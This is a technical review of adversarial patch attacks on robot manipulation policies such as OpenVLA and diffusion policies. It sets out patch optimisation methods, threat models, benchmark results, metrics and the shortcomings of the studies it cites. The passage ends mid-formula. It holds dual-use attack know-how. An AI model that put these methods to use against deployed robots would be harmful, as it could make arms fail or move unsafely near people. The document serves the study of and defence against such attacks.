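# Untargeted adversarial patch attacks on robot manipulation policies

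## Robot policies, patches and untargeted attacks

In an untargeted adversarial patch attack on a robot manipulation policy, an attacker tries to make a robot arm fail at its task by placing a specially computed coloured pattern, called an adversarial patch, within view of the robot's camera. The patch changes the images that reach the arm's controller but doesn't change the controller. The attack is untargeted because the attacker wants the arm to leave its correct path but doesn't choose where it goes instead.

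This report covers attacks on visuomotor policies, which are neural networks that map camera images, and often a written instruction, to robot actions. Much of the research deals with one type, vision-language-action (VLA) models. Developers make them by further training a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text and produces text) on recordings of robots at work.

### One control step of OpenVLA

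OpenVLA is an open-source VLA model with about seven billion parameters, and several of the attacks in this field were tested on it. Its developers trained it on 970,000 recorded robot episodes and released the weights and code (*OpenVLA*, 2024).

Each control step starts from one colour image, 224 by 224 pixels, and an instruction such as "pick up the can". A vision encoder divides the image into small squares and turns each into a vector of numbers. Computer-vision papers also call these squares patches, but they are unrelated to adversarial patches. The encoder runs two networks side by side. SigLIP captures what things are, and DINOv2 captures finer spatial detail. A small network called the projector converts the vectors into the form in which the language model, Llama 2, receives words. The language model takes the image vectors and the instruction as one sequence and produces seven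 action tokens, one at a time. Three stand for a change in position, three for a change in rotation and one for the gripper. The software translates the tokens back into numbers, the arm moves, and the camera takes a new image for the next step.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write the same chain as

$$\mathbf{y} = f_{\text{act}}\big(f_{\text{llm}}([\,f_{\text{prj}}(f_{\text{v}}(\mathbf{x})),\ \text{tok}(c)\,])\big),$$

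where $\mathbf{x}$ is the image, $c$ the instruction, $\mathbf{y}$ the action, and the functions are the vision encoder, projector, language model and action output in turn. Up to the token probabilities, every link in this chain is differentiable. Anyone who holds the weights can therefore calculate how a small change in any pixel would shift the probabilities of the action tokens, and gradient-based patch attacks rest on that calculation.

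OpenVLA runs at roughly six steps a second on a consumer graphics card. As *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) makes explicit, the only image it receives at each step is the current one. A patch that stays in view therefore distorts every step, and the policy cannot compare an odd image with earlier ones. Errors can also compound, because a wrong movement leaves the gripper in the wrong place and the next action is based on an image of it there. Researchers call one complete attempt at a task, with this feedback throughout, a rollout.

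### Action bins and continuous outputs

Each of the seven components of an action is a degree of freedom (DoF). To represent continuous movements as tokens, OpenVLA's developers divided the range of each DoF into 256 bins of equal width. The range runs from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the values in the training data, which keeps a few unusual recordings from widening the bins. The Llama tokenizer had room for only 100 new tokens, so the developers overwrote the 256 least used tokens in its vocabulary.

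On a range normalised to run from −1 to +1, one bin is slightly under 0.008 wide. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) puts the width at about 0.007 and concludes that an attacker who wants a visible effect has to take account of how far apart the bins are. OpenVLA's training loss, cross-entropy, treats the bins as unrelated classes, so if the right answer is bin 128, bin 129 is as wrong as bin 255. An attack borrowed from image classification would therefore count a shift from 128 to 129 as a success, although the arm would hardly move differently. The bins also limit what a patch can do in one step, because no action token stands for a movement beyond the percentile limits. A larger movement has to build up over several steps.

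Many newer policies don't use action tokens. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared regression and diffusion on OpenVLA. For regression, they replaced the token output with a small network that gives the action values directly, and trained it to minimise the average absolute difference from the demonstrated action. For diffusion, they trained the model to start from random noise and refine it into an action over 50 passes. Octo, a much smaller policy with 93 million parameters, also produces its actions by diffusion, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). Flow matching is a closely related method in which the network outputs velocity vectors that move a noise sample step by step to an action. The policy π0 uses flow matching, and *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) adopts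 the same approach.

Kim and colleagues chose regression, combined with predicting eight future actions in one pass. With this combination, OpenVLA's average success on a standard set of simulated tasks rose from 76.5 to 97.1 per cent. The robot carries out all eight actions before the policy receives another image, so a single frame distorted by a patch now determines eight movements.

The type of action output determines what an attacker's loss can act on. For policies that output tokens, the loss can use the probability of every bin. Regression policies output only the action values. Diffusion and flow-matching policies compute the action through repeated passes through the network, which complicates the gradient. Lu and colleagues want one patch to work on policies of several designs, so they attack the image features, which come before any action output.

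### From adversarial examples to adversarial patches

The idea of the patch comes from image classification. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make a deep network misclassify a picture by adding a hardly perceptible change, which they computed by maximising the network's prediction error. The same change could also cause errors in a second network trained on different data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed this vulnerability to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks and derived a fast way to produce such inputs. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual formal condition, which is that the distance $\|x-\tilde{x}\|$ between the original input and the altered one is very small while the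 network's classification changes.

A faint change to every pixel is of little use to someone who cannot access the camera's data. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, let the pixels in one region change by any amount and left the rest of the image alone. They optimised a single pattern over many pictures so that it would work in scenes they had never photographed. In their best-known demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. With the printed sticker beside the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence. A picture of a real toaster, used as a control, was far less effective.

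Brown and colleagues' explanation of the result does not apply directly to robots. They argued that a classifier must give one label to an image that may contain several things, so it learns to detect the most salient one, and the patch is more salient than any real object. A manipulation policy outputs a movement, and the right movement depends on the relative positions of the gripper, the object and the goal. In simulation, Wang and colleagues placed their patches where they covered neither the robot nor the objects, so the patches were not simply hiding them.

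### Pasting a patch into a frame

In software, the attacker replaces part of each camera frame with the patch. In slightly simplified notation, Lu and colleagues define the operation as

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = M\odot R(\boldsymbol{\delta},T) + (1-M)\odot \mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathcal{S}(\boldsymbol{\delta})<\rho .$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the clean frame at a given step, $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ the patched one, $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ the patch, and $T$ a geometric transformation that fixes its position, skew and rotation. $R(\boldsymbol{\delta},T)$ is the patch drawn in that pose. The mask $M$ equals 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term fills in the patch and the second keeps the scene around it. The last condition keeps the patch's area $\mathcal{S}(\boldsymbol{\delta})$ below a budget $\rho$. The budgets are small. For example, a patch covering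 5 per cent of OpenVLA's input image measures about 50 by 50 pixels. During optimisation the policy's weights stay fixed, and the gradient changes only the colours inside the patch.

A printed patch appears to the camera at a different angle, distance and brightness each time. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, addressed this problem for classifiers, where ordinary adversarial examples often stopped working after a slight change of viewpoint. Their method, expectation over transformation, optimises the average result over a family of random transformations. At every gradient step, the attacker applies newly drawn transformations, computes the gradient through them and updates the pattern. They used the method to colour a 3D-printed turtle, which a classifier labelled a rifle in 82 per cent of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints. A baseball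 coloured by the same method was classified as an espresso in 59 per cent. They also found that a wider family of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object.

The robot attacks inherit this procedure, sometimes in a reduced form. Wang and colleagues apply the transformation

$$\begin{bmatrix}1 & sh_y\\ sh_x & 1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\cos\theta & -\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta\end{bmatrix},$$

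a shear followed or preceded by a rotation, with the shear factors $sh_x, sh_y$ and the angle $\theta$ drawn at random. The formula has no terms for lighting or for colour errors in printing, both of which Athalye and colleagues included when they made physical objects.

Putting the pieces together, Lu and colleagues define the best universal patch, one fixed patch for many frames and scenes, as

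$$\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\star}\in\arg\max_{\mathcal{S}(\boldsymbol{\delta})<\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x},\,T}\big[\mathcal{J}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}};\pi)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the attacked policy and $\mathcal{J}$ measures the harm done, for example the size of the action error. There is a gap between this formula and a real attack. The frames $\mathbf{x}$ usually come from a fixed collection, such as recorded demonstrations in which the arm behaves properly. Once a patch has pushed the arm off course, the camera delivers frames that may look quite different, and a large average error on the recordings does not guarantee that a rollout will fail.

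### Untargeted and targeted attacks

An untargeted attack aims to make the policy output any action other than the correct one. In the simplest version, the attacker maximises the cross-entropy between the policy's output and the correct action tokens, which lowers the probability of the correct bins without specifying which other bins should gain it. Wang and colleagues use this attack as a baseline and call it the Untargeted Manipulation Attack (UMA). In a targeted attack, the attacker minimises the cross-entropy between the output and an action the attacker chooses. The same team's Targeted Manipulation Attack (TMA) uses a target value of zero for each attacked DoF, regardless of what the task requires at that moment.

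*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes DURA, a targeted attack that also makes its patches look like ordinary pictures. The attacker chooses an action in advance, such as staying still or moving forward, and the patch is meant to make the robot perform that action whenever the patch is in view. The team tested a printed patch on a real Franka arm that had to put a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the patch appeared, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back.

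In simulation, with gradient access, every rollout of OpenVLA failed under DURA. The same paper also lists a 100 per cent failure rate for the untargeted attack UADA (Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack), so failure alone is not evidence that an attacker is steering the arm. Han and colleagues therefore also report attack precision, the share of steps at which the arm carries out the attacker's chosen action. An untargeted attack has no chosen action, so its evaluation has to rely on failed tasks and on distance from the correct movement. Control patches are important here because some of the harm from any patch may come from the mere presence of an unfamiliar object in the image. When Han and colleagues inserted an ordinary, unoptimised picture into the frame, OpenVLA's average failure rate rose from 23.5 to 39.5 per cent.

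The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks is not always sharp. UADA pushes an action value towards whichever end of its range is farther from the correct value, and UPA (Untargeted Position-aware Attack) turns the gripper's movement away from the correct direction. Both losses aim at something, but the attacker does not choose the aim, which follows from the correct action and changes with it. For example, if the correct bin for forward movement is 200, UADA aims at bin 0, and if the correct bin a moment later is 40, it aims at bin 255. The distinction would nearly vanish in a task that requires the arm to move forward at almost every step, because UADA's aim would hardly change and the attack would amount to a steady push backwards.

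Han and colleagues group the attacks by the information they require. UMA, UADA and UPA require the correct action for every frame used in the optimisation, while TMA and DURA require only the action the attacker has chosen. This grouping nearly matches the division between untargeted and targeted attacks, but it should not replace it, because UPA-RFAS (unrelated to UPA), an attack by Lu and colleagues, is untargeted and yet its basic loss needs no correct actions. That loss pushes the policy's internal features for a patched image away from those for the same image without the patch.

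### What the attacker can access

Patch attackers control part of what the camera records. In Han and colleagues' threat model, attackers cannot change the policy's weights, its training data, the robot's state or the instruction. Attackers differ in how much they know about the policy when they compute the patch.

With white-box access, the attacker can compute the gradients of the attacked policy, as anyone can for an openly released model such as OpenVLA. A black-box attacker works without gradients, for example by querying the policy with images and instructions and observing the actions it returns. DURA has a query-based version that tests many slightly different patches and estimates from the results how to change the pattern. By default it makes 100 updates with 2,048 queries each, or about 205,000 queries for one patch, and the resulting patches made 86.0 per cent of OpenVLA rollouts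 fail. That many queries is feasible on a private copy of the model, but a single robot answering six times a second would need more than nine hours to answer them.

The other way is transfer, which requires no prior contact with the attacked policy. The attacker optimises the patch on an accessible model, the surrogate, and then uses it on a different model, the victim. Brown and colleagues had already done this with classifiers, computing a patch on four networks and testing it on a fifth. A successful transfer is weaker evidence when the two models are closely related. Wang and colleagues optimised some of their patches on an OpenVLA model fine-tuned on one group of tasks, and tested them on victims that included OpenVLA models fine-tuned on other groups. They label these tests as transfer, but the surrogate and these victims share an architecture and most of their training. Lu and colleagues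 class the earlier patch attacks as white-box and take on the harder problem of attacking policies with a different design.

### LIBERO and BridgeData V2

Most of the numbers above come from LIBERO, a simulation benchmark that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) originally built to study robots that learn one task after another. It contains 130 tasks, each with written instructions and 50 human demonstrations. The simulator checks a task's goal as a set of logical conditions, such as the bowl being on the plate, so success and failure are unambiguous.

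Attack papers normally use four suites of ten tasks. Wang and colleagues run each task 50 times, or 500 rollouts per suite, and count a rollout as failed if it exceeds a time limit. Their results without a patch for OpenVLA models, each fine-tuned on one suite, show how much the suites differ in difficulty.

| Suite | What distinguishes the tasks | Failure rate without a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to move, given its location | 15.3% |
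| Object | Which object to pick up and place | 11.6% |
| Goal | What to do with the same objects in the same layout | 20.8% |
| Long | Varied objects and layouts, with longer sequences of actions | 46.3% |

The policy fails almost half the time on the Long suite even without a patch, so a patch can raise the failure rate by at most 54 percentage points, compared with 88 on the Object suite. A failure rate under attack is therefore hard to interpret without the failure rate in the clean scene.

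*BridgeData V2* (Walke, Black and colleagues, 2023) contains 60,096 trajectories recorded with a real, low-cost WidowX 250 arm in 24 environments, many of them toy kitchens. People guided the arm in 50,365 of the trajectories, and a simple script controlled it in the other 9,731. The tasks draw on 13 skills, from picking up objects to folding cloth, and the actions have the same seven components as OpenVLA's.

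An attacker can paste a patch into a BridgeData V2 frame and measure how far the predicted action strays from the recorded one, but cannot tell whether the task would have failed, because the recorded scene does not change in response to the predicted action. Wang and colleagues therefore optimise some patches on BridgeData V2 and count failures in LIBERO. They call this their "physical" setting, although they paste the patches and run the rollouts in software. Their trials with a real UR10e arm are a separate experiment.

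## How deviation is measured

Researchers measure how much a patch changes a single action, the path of the gripper and the outcome of the task. An attack that scores high on one measure can score low on another.

### Errors in a single action

Wang and colleagues introduced normalised action discrepancy (NAD), which divides the error in an action by the largest error possible at that step. For a DoF $i$ with limits $y_i^{\min}$ and $y_i^{\max}$, correct value $y_i$ and output $\hat y_i$,

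$$\mathrm{NAD}=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\frac{|\hat y_i-y_i|}{\max\left(y_i-y_i^{\min},\ y_i^{\max}-y_i\right)},$$

where $I$ is the set of DoFs under attack. Suppose a DoF runs from −1 to 1, the correct value is 0.2 and the policy outputs −0.4. The error is 0.6. The farthest permitted value is −1, which is 1.2 away, so the NAD is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5.

NAD's denominator depends on the correct action, so an error of 0.6 scores 0.6 when the correct value is 0 but 0.3 when it is 1. NAD also ignores the sign of the error. An arm that errs to the left at every step gets the same average as one that alternates between left and right errors of the same size, although only the first ends up far from its path.

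Wang and colleagues calculate NAD on recorded frames and treat the recorded action as correct. Even an unpatched policy doesn't reproduce the recordings exactly, so its NAD is above zero. The team doesn't report NAD for the unpatched policy or for a random patch, so readers can't tell how much of a reported value, such as 21.0 per cent for UADA on forward movement, is the policy's ordinary error. Values from different datasets are also not comparable. The same attack scored 32.6 per cent on BridgeData V2, and the team attributes the difference to the greater variety of real recordings.

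Angular deviation is the angle between the movement the policy chooses with the patch, $\hat{\mathbf a}$, and the one it chooses without it, $\mathbf a$:

$$\theta=\arccos\frac{\mathbf a\cdot\hat{\mathbf a}}{\|\mathbf a\|\,\|\hat{\mathbf a}\|}.$$

If the arm should move 10 mm forward and instead moves 10 mm forward and 10 mm to the left, the angle between the two movements is 45 degrees. At 60 degrees, half the length of the step still goes in the right direction. The angle ignores how far the arm moves, so a movement in the right direction but ten times too long has an angle of zero. The angle also becomes unreliable when the correct movement is very small.

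Xiaofei Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Wang and colleagues above, used this measure on LIBERO's Long suite in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. They let the policy run normally for a number of frames, inserted the patch and measured the angle at the first patched frame. Most deviations were between 30 and 60 degrees. The first patched frame is a sensible choice because the patched and unpatched runs have the same history up to that point, so the patch alone accounts for the difference. A few steps later, the arm is in a different place in each run, and the correct movement is no longer the same.

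### Failed and delayed tasks

The failure rate is one minus the success rate. It comes from complete rollouts, so it reflects any recovery the policy makes and depends on the time limit. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues allow 220 steps on the Spatial suite, 280 on Object, 300 on Goal and 520 on Long. A Spatial rollout that would have succeeded at step 230 therefore counts as a failure.

The measured size of an attack's effect also depends on how researchers compare it with the unpatched runs. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed a patterned sphere in front of RDT, a diffusion policy for two-armed robots. The average success rate fell by 32.3 percentage points in easy scenes and by 31.2 points in hard scenes, which had random lighting and clutter. RDT succeeded much less often in the hard scenes to begin with, so the relative drop was larger there. With the sphere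 present, RDT kept a little under half of its original success rate in the easy scenes and only about 6 per cent in the hard ones.

A patch can also slow the arm down without stopping it from finishing. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues capture this with a normalised attack success rate. A failed rollout scores 1, and a completed one scores

$$\frac{\max(0,\ T_{\text{attack}}-T_{\text{benign}})}{T_{\max}+1-T_{\text{benign}}},$$

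where $T_{\text{benign}}$ and $T_{\text{attack}}$ are the numbers of steps to completion without and with the patch, and $T_{\max}$ is the time limit. If a task takes 100 steps without the patch and 160 with it, and the limit is 220, the score is 60/121, or about 0.50. With the Long suite's limit of 520 steps, the same delay would score 60/421, or 0.14. The measure therefore expresses delay as a share of the time to spare and says little about how long the delay was.

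The failure rate and the normalised rate can differ widely. When Xiaofei Wang and colleagues optimised a UADA patch on only the first 10 frames of Long tasks, it produced a failure rate of 12.0 per cent and a normalised rate of 73.3 per cent. Both figures can be right only if the completed rollouts had an average score of about 0.70. The 12.0 per cent is also puzzling because a different group, Wang and colleagues, found that OpenVLA failed 46.3 per cent of Long rollouts with no patch. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues may have left out rollouts that fail unpatched, for which $T_{\text{benign}}$ doesn't exist, but they don't say so, and they give no unpatched failure rate for LIBERO.

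### Changes in the gripper's path

Curvature describes how sharply a path bends. For a path $\mathbf r(t)$ it is

$$\kappa(t)=\frac{\|\mathbf r'(t)\times\mathbf r''(t)\|}{\|\mathbf r'(t)\|^3}.$$

A straight line has a curvature of zero, and a circular arc with a radius of 50 mm has a curvature of 1/50, or 0.02 per millimetre. Robot positions are recorded as separate points, so Xiaofei Wang and colleagues first fit a smooth curve, a cubic spline, through them. They use curvature because normal robot movements tend to be smooth, and they describe it as a stand-in for irregular motion rather than a measure of failure. They are right to make this distinction, because an arm that travels in a straight line to the wrong object has zero curvature. A nearly stationary arm that trembles can also have very high curvature, because the formula for curvature has speed in its denominator and the arm's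 speed is close to zero.

Yang and colleagues use a simpler measure of jerky movement. They scale each step to a vector of length 1 and take the distance between consecutive vectors. The result is 0 for straight movement, about 1.41 for a right-angled turn and 2 for a complete reversal.

To measure how far the arm has strayed, the same team compares the gripper's position $\hat{\mathbf p}_t$ under attack with its position $\mathbf p_t$ in an unpatched run at the same moment. Their Trajectory Discrepancy is

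$$\mathrm{TD}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\|\mathbf p_t-\hat{\mathbf p}_t\|}{\|\mathbf p_T-\mathbf p_0\|}.$$

If the two positions are 80 mm apart on average and the unpatched path ends 400 mm from where it began, TD is 0.2. The formula divides by the straight-line distance from start to end, although the team describes the denominator as the length of the path. In a task such as shaking a bottle, the gripper travels a long way but may stop near its starting point, so a small deviation produces a large TD. Delay also counts as deviation. An arm that follows the 400 mm path exactly, at 4 mm a step but ten steps late, is about 40 mm behind for most of the run and has a TD of roughly 0.1.

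### How action errors accumulate

A simple model shows how an error in each action turns into an error in the path. Let $e_t$ be the gripper's distance from its correct path at step $t$, $b$ the extra error that the patch adds at each step, and $k$ the share of the existing error that the policy corrects at each step. Then

$$e_{t+1}=(1-k)\,e_t+b,\qquad\text{so from } e_0=0,\qquad e_n=\frac{b}{k}\left(1-(1-k)^n\right).$$

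If a patch adds a bias of 2 mm per step, a policy that corrects none of its error ($k=0$) accumulates 100 mm of error after 50 steps. A policy that corrects a tenth of its error at each step ($k=0.1$) levels off at 2/0.1 = 20 mm, where it removes as much error per step as the patch adds. The patch and the action error are the same in both cases, so whether the task fails depends on $k$ and on whether the task tolerates a 20 mm error.

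Errors build up like this only if they point the same way. If the 2 mm went left or right at random, the typical distance after 50 uncorrected steps would be about 2 × √50, or 14 mm. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent the direction is in *Beyond Patch Removal*. They used an attack called EDPA on the version of OpenVLA that outputs eight actions at a time, and compared the action error in each group of eight with the error in the next. The average cosine similarity between successive errors, where 1 means an identical direction, was 0.813 for the optimised patch and 0.370 for a random one on the Long suite, and 0.699 and 0.241 on the Goal suite. Optimised patches therefore produce persistent errors, which NAD cannot distinguish from alternating ones.

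In the model, $k$ depends only on the policy, but a patch can affect it too. A policy uses visual input to locate the gripper and correct its course, and the patch distorts that input. In an unfamiliar position, a policy may move farther off course, which makes $k$ negative. With $k=-0.1$, the same 2 mm bias produces a calculated deviation of more than 2.3 metres after 50 steps.

### The compounding-error bound

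The theory of imitation learning, in which a policy learns by copying demonstrations, has a well-known result on this problem. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, considered policies trained only on an expert's recordings and derived a bound that grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as

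$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^{*})+T^{2}\varepsilon .$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $J$ the expected total cost of a run, $\pi^*$ the expert, and $\varepsilon$ the probability that the learned policy $\pi$ chooses a different action from the expert in a situation the expert would encounter. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The bound arises because the first mistake can come at any of $T$ steps, with probability about $\varepsilon$ each time, and the policy may then never recover, incurring the full cost for up to $T$ remaining steps. For a task of 220 steps and a mistake probability of one in a thousand, the bound allows an extra cost of 48.4. If each mistake added cost only at the step on which it occurred, the extra cost would be 0.22.

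Ross and colleagues prove a second bound, $J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon$, under which growth need not be quadratic. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the learned policy itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ stays small and the cost grows only in proportion to $T$. In the worst case, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) shows that without further assumptions no learning method can avoid quadratic growth, even when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation.

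The bound's assumptions limit how well it applies to patches. It treats each action as either right or wrong, so it can be applied to OpenVLA's bins only if a shift to the neighbouring bin counts as a full mistake. With continuous actions, nearly every action would count as wrong, because a policy almost never matches the expert's number exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that the worst case is worse for continuous actions. For some tasks, any smooth, deterministic policy that learns only from demonstrations makes errors in use that exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor exponential in $T$, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. In their simulations, diffusion policies accumulated less error than ordinary imitation, and executing four or eight actions at a time reduced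 it further.

One can treat the policy and the patch together as a new policy and measure its $\varepsilon$ on patched recordings. However, the bound $T^2\varepsilon$ is useless for a 220-step task once $\varepsilon$ is above 1/220, or 0.45 per cent, because it then exceeds 220, the maximum possible total cost. A strong patch makes far more actions wrong than that. The bound is also an upper limit, so it shows that small errors can ruin a task, but rollouts are needed to find out whether they do.

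### Why the measures disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from when in the task an error occurs. A gripper can stray 30 mm while crossing empty space and still arrive in the right place, but it misses a handle with 5 mm of clearance if it is 8 mm off when it closes. A large error can also affect a degree of freedom that the task doesn't need, such as a rotation that Wang and colleagues found to be redundant for grasping a bowl.

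Failure rate also has a ceiling, so it may not reflect differences in deviation between attacks that almost always succeed. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, UMA and UADA patches aimed at forward movement both made 99.8 per cent of rollouts fail, although their NADs were 14.1 and 21.0 per cent respectively. The two measures can also rank attacks differently. When the same team attacked all three position DoFs, UPA had a higher NAD than UMA (14.5 against 11.4 per cent) but a lower failure rate (89.7 against 99.5 per cent).

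Yang and colleagues also found that a larger deviation from the path did not always mean more failures. When they optimised their sphere only to push RDT off its path, TD was 0.16 and success in the easy scenes fell by 11.4 points. When they optimised it only to make tasks fail, TD was 0.08 but success fell by 14.8 points.

Wu and colleagues tested most directly whether the size of the action errors explains the failures. They let the patch act for a while, removed it, and checked whether the policy could still finish the task in the remaining time. For comparison, they ran the same episodes with no patch and with a random patch. In two further conditions, they showed the policy clean images and added errors to its actions, equal in average size to those the optimised patch had caused. These errors took a new random direction each time in one condition and kept one random direction throughout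 the episode in the other. The table gives the share of Long episodes that the policy completed after the disturbance ended. With no disturbance, it completed all of them.

| Disturbance ended | Optimised patch | Equal errors, one direction | Equal errors, changing direction | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the patch first took effect | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| One group of actions later | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
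| Two groups later | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| Five groups later | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% |

After two seconds (five groups of eight actions), the arm completed 36.2 per cent of tasks from the states it had reached under the optimised patch, compared with 87.0 per cent from those it had reached after equally large errors in a constant direction. The difference was 50.7 points (95 per cent interval 37.7 to 62.3). Results on the Goal suite were similar, at 39.3 per cent with the patch and 85.4 per cent with constant-direction errors.

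The size and persistence of the errors are therefore not enough to explain the failures. Wu and colleagues don't identify the missing factor. One possible explanation is that a random direction spreads the error over all components of the action, while an optimised patch may concentrate it on the components the task needs at that moment. The experiment covers one attack in simulation, but it is a good reason not to infer failure rates from NAD.

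### Controls and sample sizes

An experiment needs comparison runs with no patch and with an unoptimised patch of the same size in the same place. Results with unoptimised patches vary widely. OpenVLA's average failure rate across the four suites rose to only 28.3 per cent when Wang and colleagues pasted in random noise, compared with 39.5 per cent when Han and colleagues used an ordinary picture.

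The difference is even larger on the Long suite. Noise patches lowered OpenVLA's success rate from 53.7 to 51.6 per cent in Wang and colleagues' test, while a random patch lowered it from 54.2 to 24.2 per cent in Wu and colleagues' test. Both teams used patches covering about 5 per cent of the image. Placement is one possible reason for the difference, since Wang and colleagues kept their patches clear of the robot and the objects, while Wu and colleagues put the random patch wherever the optimised one went. Because results can differ this much between papers, each study needs its own random-patch control. Wu and colleagues' optimised patch reduced success to 0.8 per cent, but their random patch alone caused more than half of that fall.

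Covering a task object is a separate problem, because even a plain grey square over the bowl would make the task fail. A patch pasted at fixed pixels may be clear of task objects in the first frame but cover one that later passes behind it.

Starting the patched and unpatched runs from identical conditions removes another source of variation, but identical conditions are hard to reproduce. Wu and colleagues found that a standard LIBERO snapshot leaves out the gripper's internal command, the last camera image and some settings that fix the position of furniture, so two runs from the same snapshot could diverge even without a patch. The missing gripper command alone could change the first action by 0.148 on the normalised scale, about 19 of OpenVLA's bins.

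The number of trials determines how much of a difference could be chance. For a failure rate $p$ measured in $n$ independent trials, the usual approximate 95 per cent interval is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 50 trials and a failure rate of 50 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 36 to 64 per cent, a margin of 13.9 points either way. With 500 trials, the margin shrinks to 4.4 points. Fifty trials are enough to detect a large effect. On a real arm, Xiaofei Wang and colleagues recorded a fall in success from 72 to 12 per cent on one task, with 50 trials in each condition, and the intervals (about 60 to 84 and 3 to 21 per cent) are far apart. But they didn't test a random printed patch, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the fall an ordinary 18 cm square in the workspace would have caused.

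The formula assumes independent trials, but 500 rollouts of ten tasks are not independent. With random noise on the Spatial suite, Wang and colleagues report an average failure rate of 28.8 per cent and a standard deviation of 24.2 points between tasks, so a few sensitive tasks may account for much of the average. Wu and colleagues allow for this by resampling their matched episodes within each task. Yang and colleagues report the mean of ten random seeds per task, but their table contains rates such as 83 and 38 per cent, which ten single attempts cannot produce. Each seed must therefore include several rollouts, and a reader cannot calculate the interval without knowing how many. More rollouts also don't help with variation between patches, because testing one optimised patch 500 times measures the effect of that patch only.

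### Force, speed and collisions

Wang and colleagues motivate UADA by arguing that larger actions usually mean more forceful movements and greater danger, and they cite safety standards that limit a robot's force and speed, but they measure neither. They describe erratic movements in their trials with a real arm as a significant risk to people, but give no figures. NAD cannot substitute for these measurements because it also counts deviations that slow or stop the arm. If the correct forward value is 0.8 and the patch makes the policy output 0, the NAD is 0.8/1.8, or 0.44, even though the arm has only stopped moving forward.

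Yang et al. and Xiaofei Wang et al. don't report forces, speeds or collisions either. The closest thing to a collision measure is Wu et al.'s count of the steps the robot spent in contact with its surroundings. On the Long suite, the average was 8.9 steps with the optimised patch, 3.9 with the random patch and 0.5 with no patch. On the Goal suite, contact was negligible in every condition. The count doesn't measure how hard the contact was. No object left the workspace in any run, and every failure was a timeout.

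## Patches against diffusion policies

Chen, Xue and Chen (2024) made patches for diffusion policies in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, half a year before Wang and colleagues published their attacks on OpenVLA. These policies are smaller than OpenVLA and have no language model. Each receives camera images but no instruction, and was trained on human demonstrations of a single task.

### From noise to an action sequence

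A diffusion policy outputs a short sequence of future actions. It starts from a sequence $\boldsymbol\tau_K$ of random numbers and refines it in $K$ steps. At each step a network $\epsilon_\theta$, the denoiser, estimates the noise that the sequence still contains, and the policy subtracts part of that estimate:

$$\boldsymbol\tau_{k-1}=\alpha_k\big(\boldsymbol\tau_k-\lambda_k\,\epsilon_\theta(\boldsymbol\tau_k,k,I)+\sigma_k\mathbf z\big).$$

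Here $I$ stands for the camera images, $\alpha_k$, $\lambda_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are fixed numbers for each step, and $\mathbf z$ is fresh random noise. The calculation uses the images at every step. The robot carries out the first few actions of the finished sequence, then the policy starts again with new images and new noise. To train the denoiser, developers add known noise to a demonstrated sequence and reduce the squared error of the denoiser's estimate.

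The most direct attack would push the finished action sequence as far as possible from a good one. To compute the gradient, the attacker has to backpropagate through all $K$ denoising steps, because each step's output is the next step's input. With 100 steps, one update of the patch takes about 100 times as much computation as with a single step.

Chen and colleagues avoid the chain by turning the training loss round. Their untargeted attack solves

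$$\max_{\boldsymbol\delta}\ \mathbb E\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(\boldsymbol\tau^{*}+\boldsymbol\epsilon_k,\,k,\,\tilde I)-\boldsymbol\epsilon_k\big\|^2,$$

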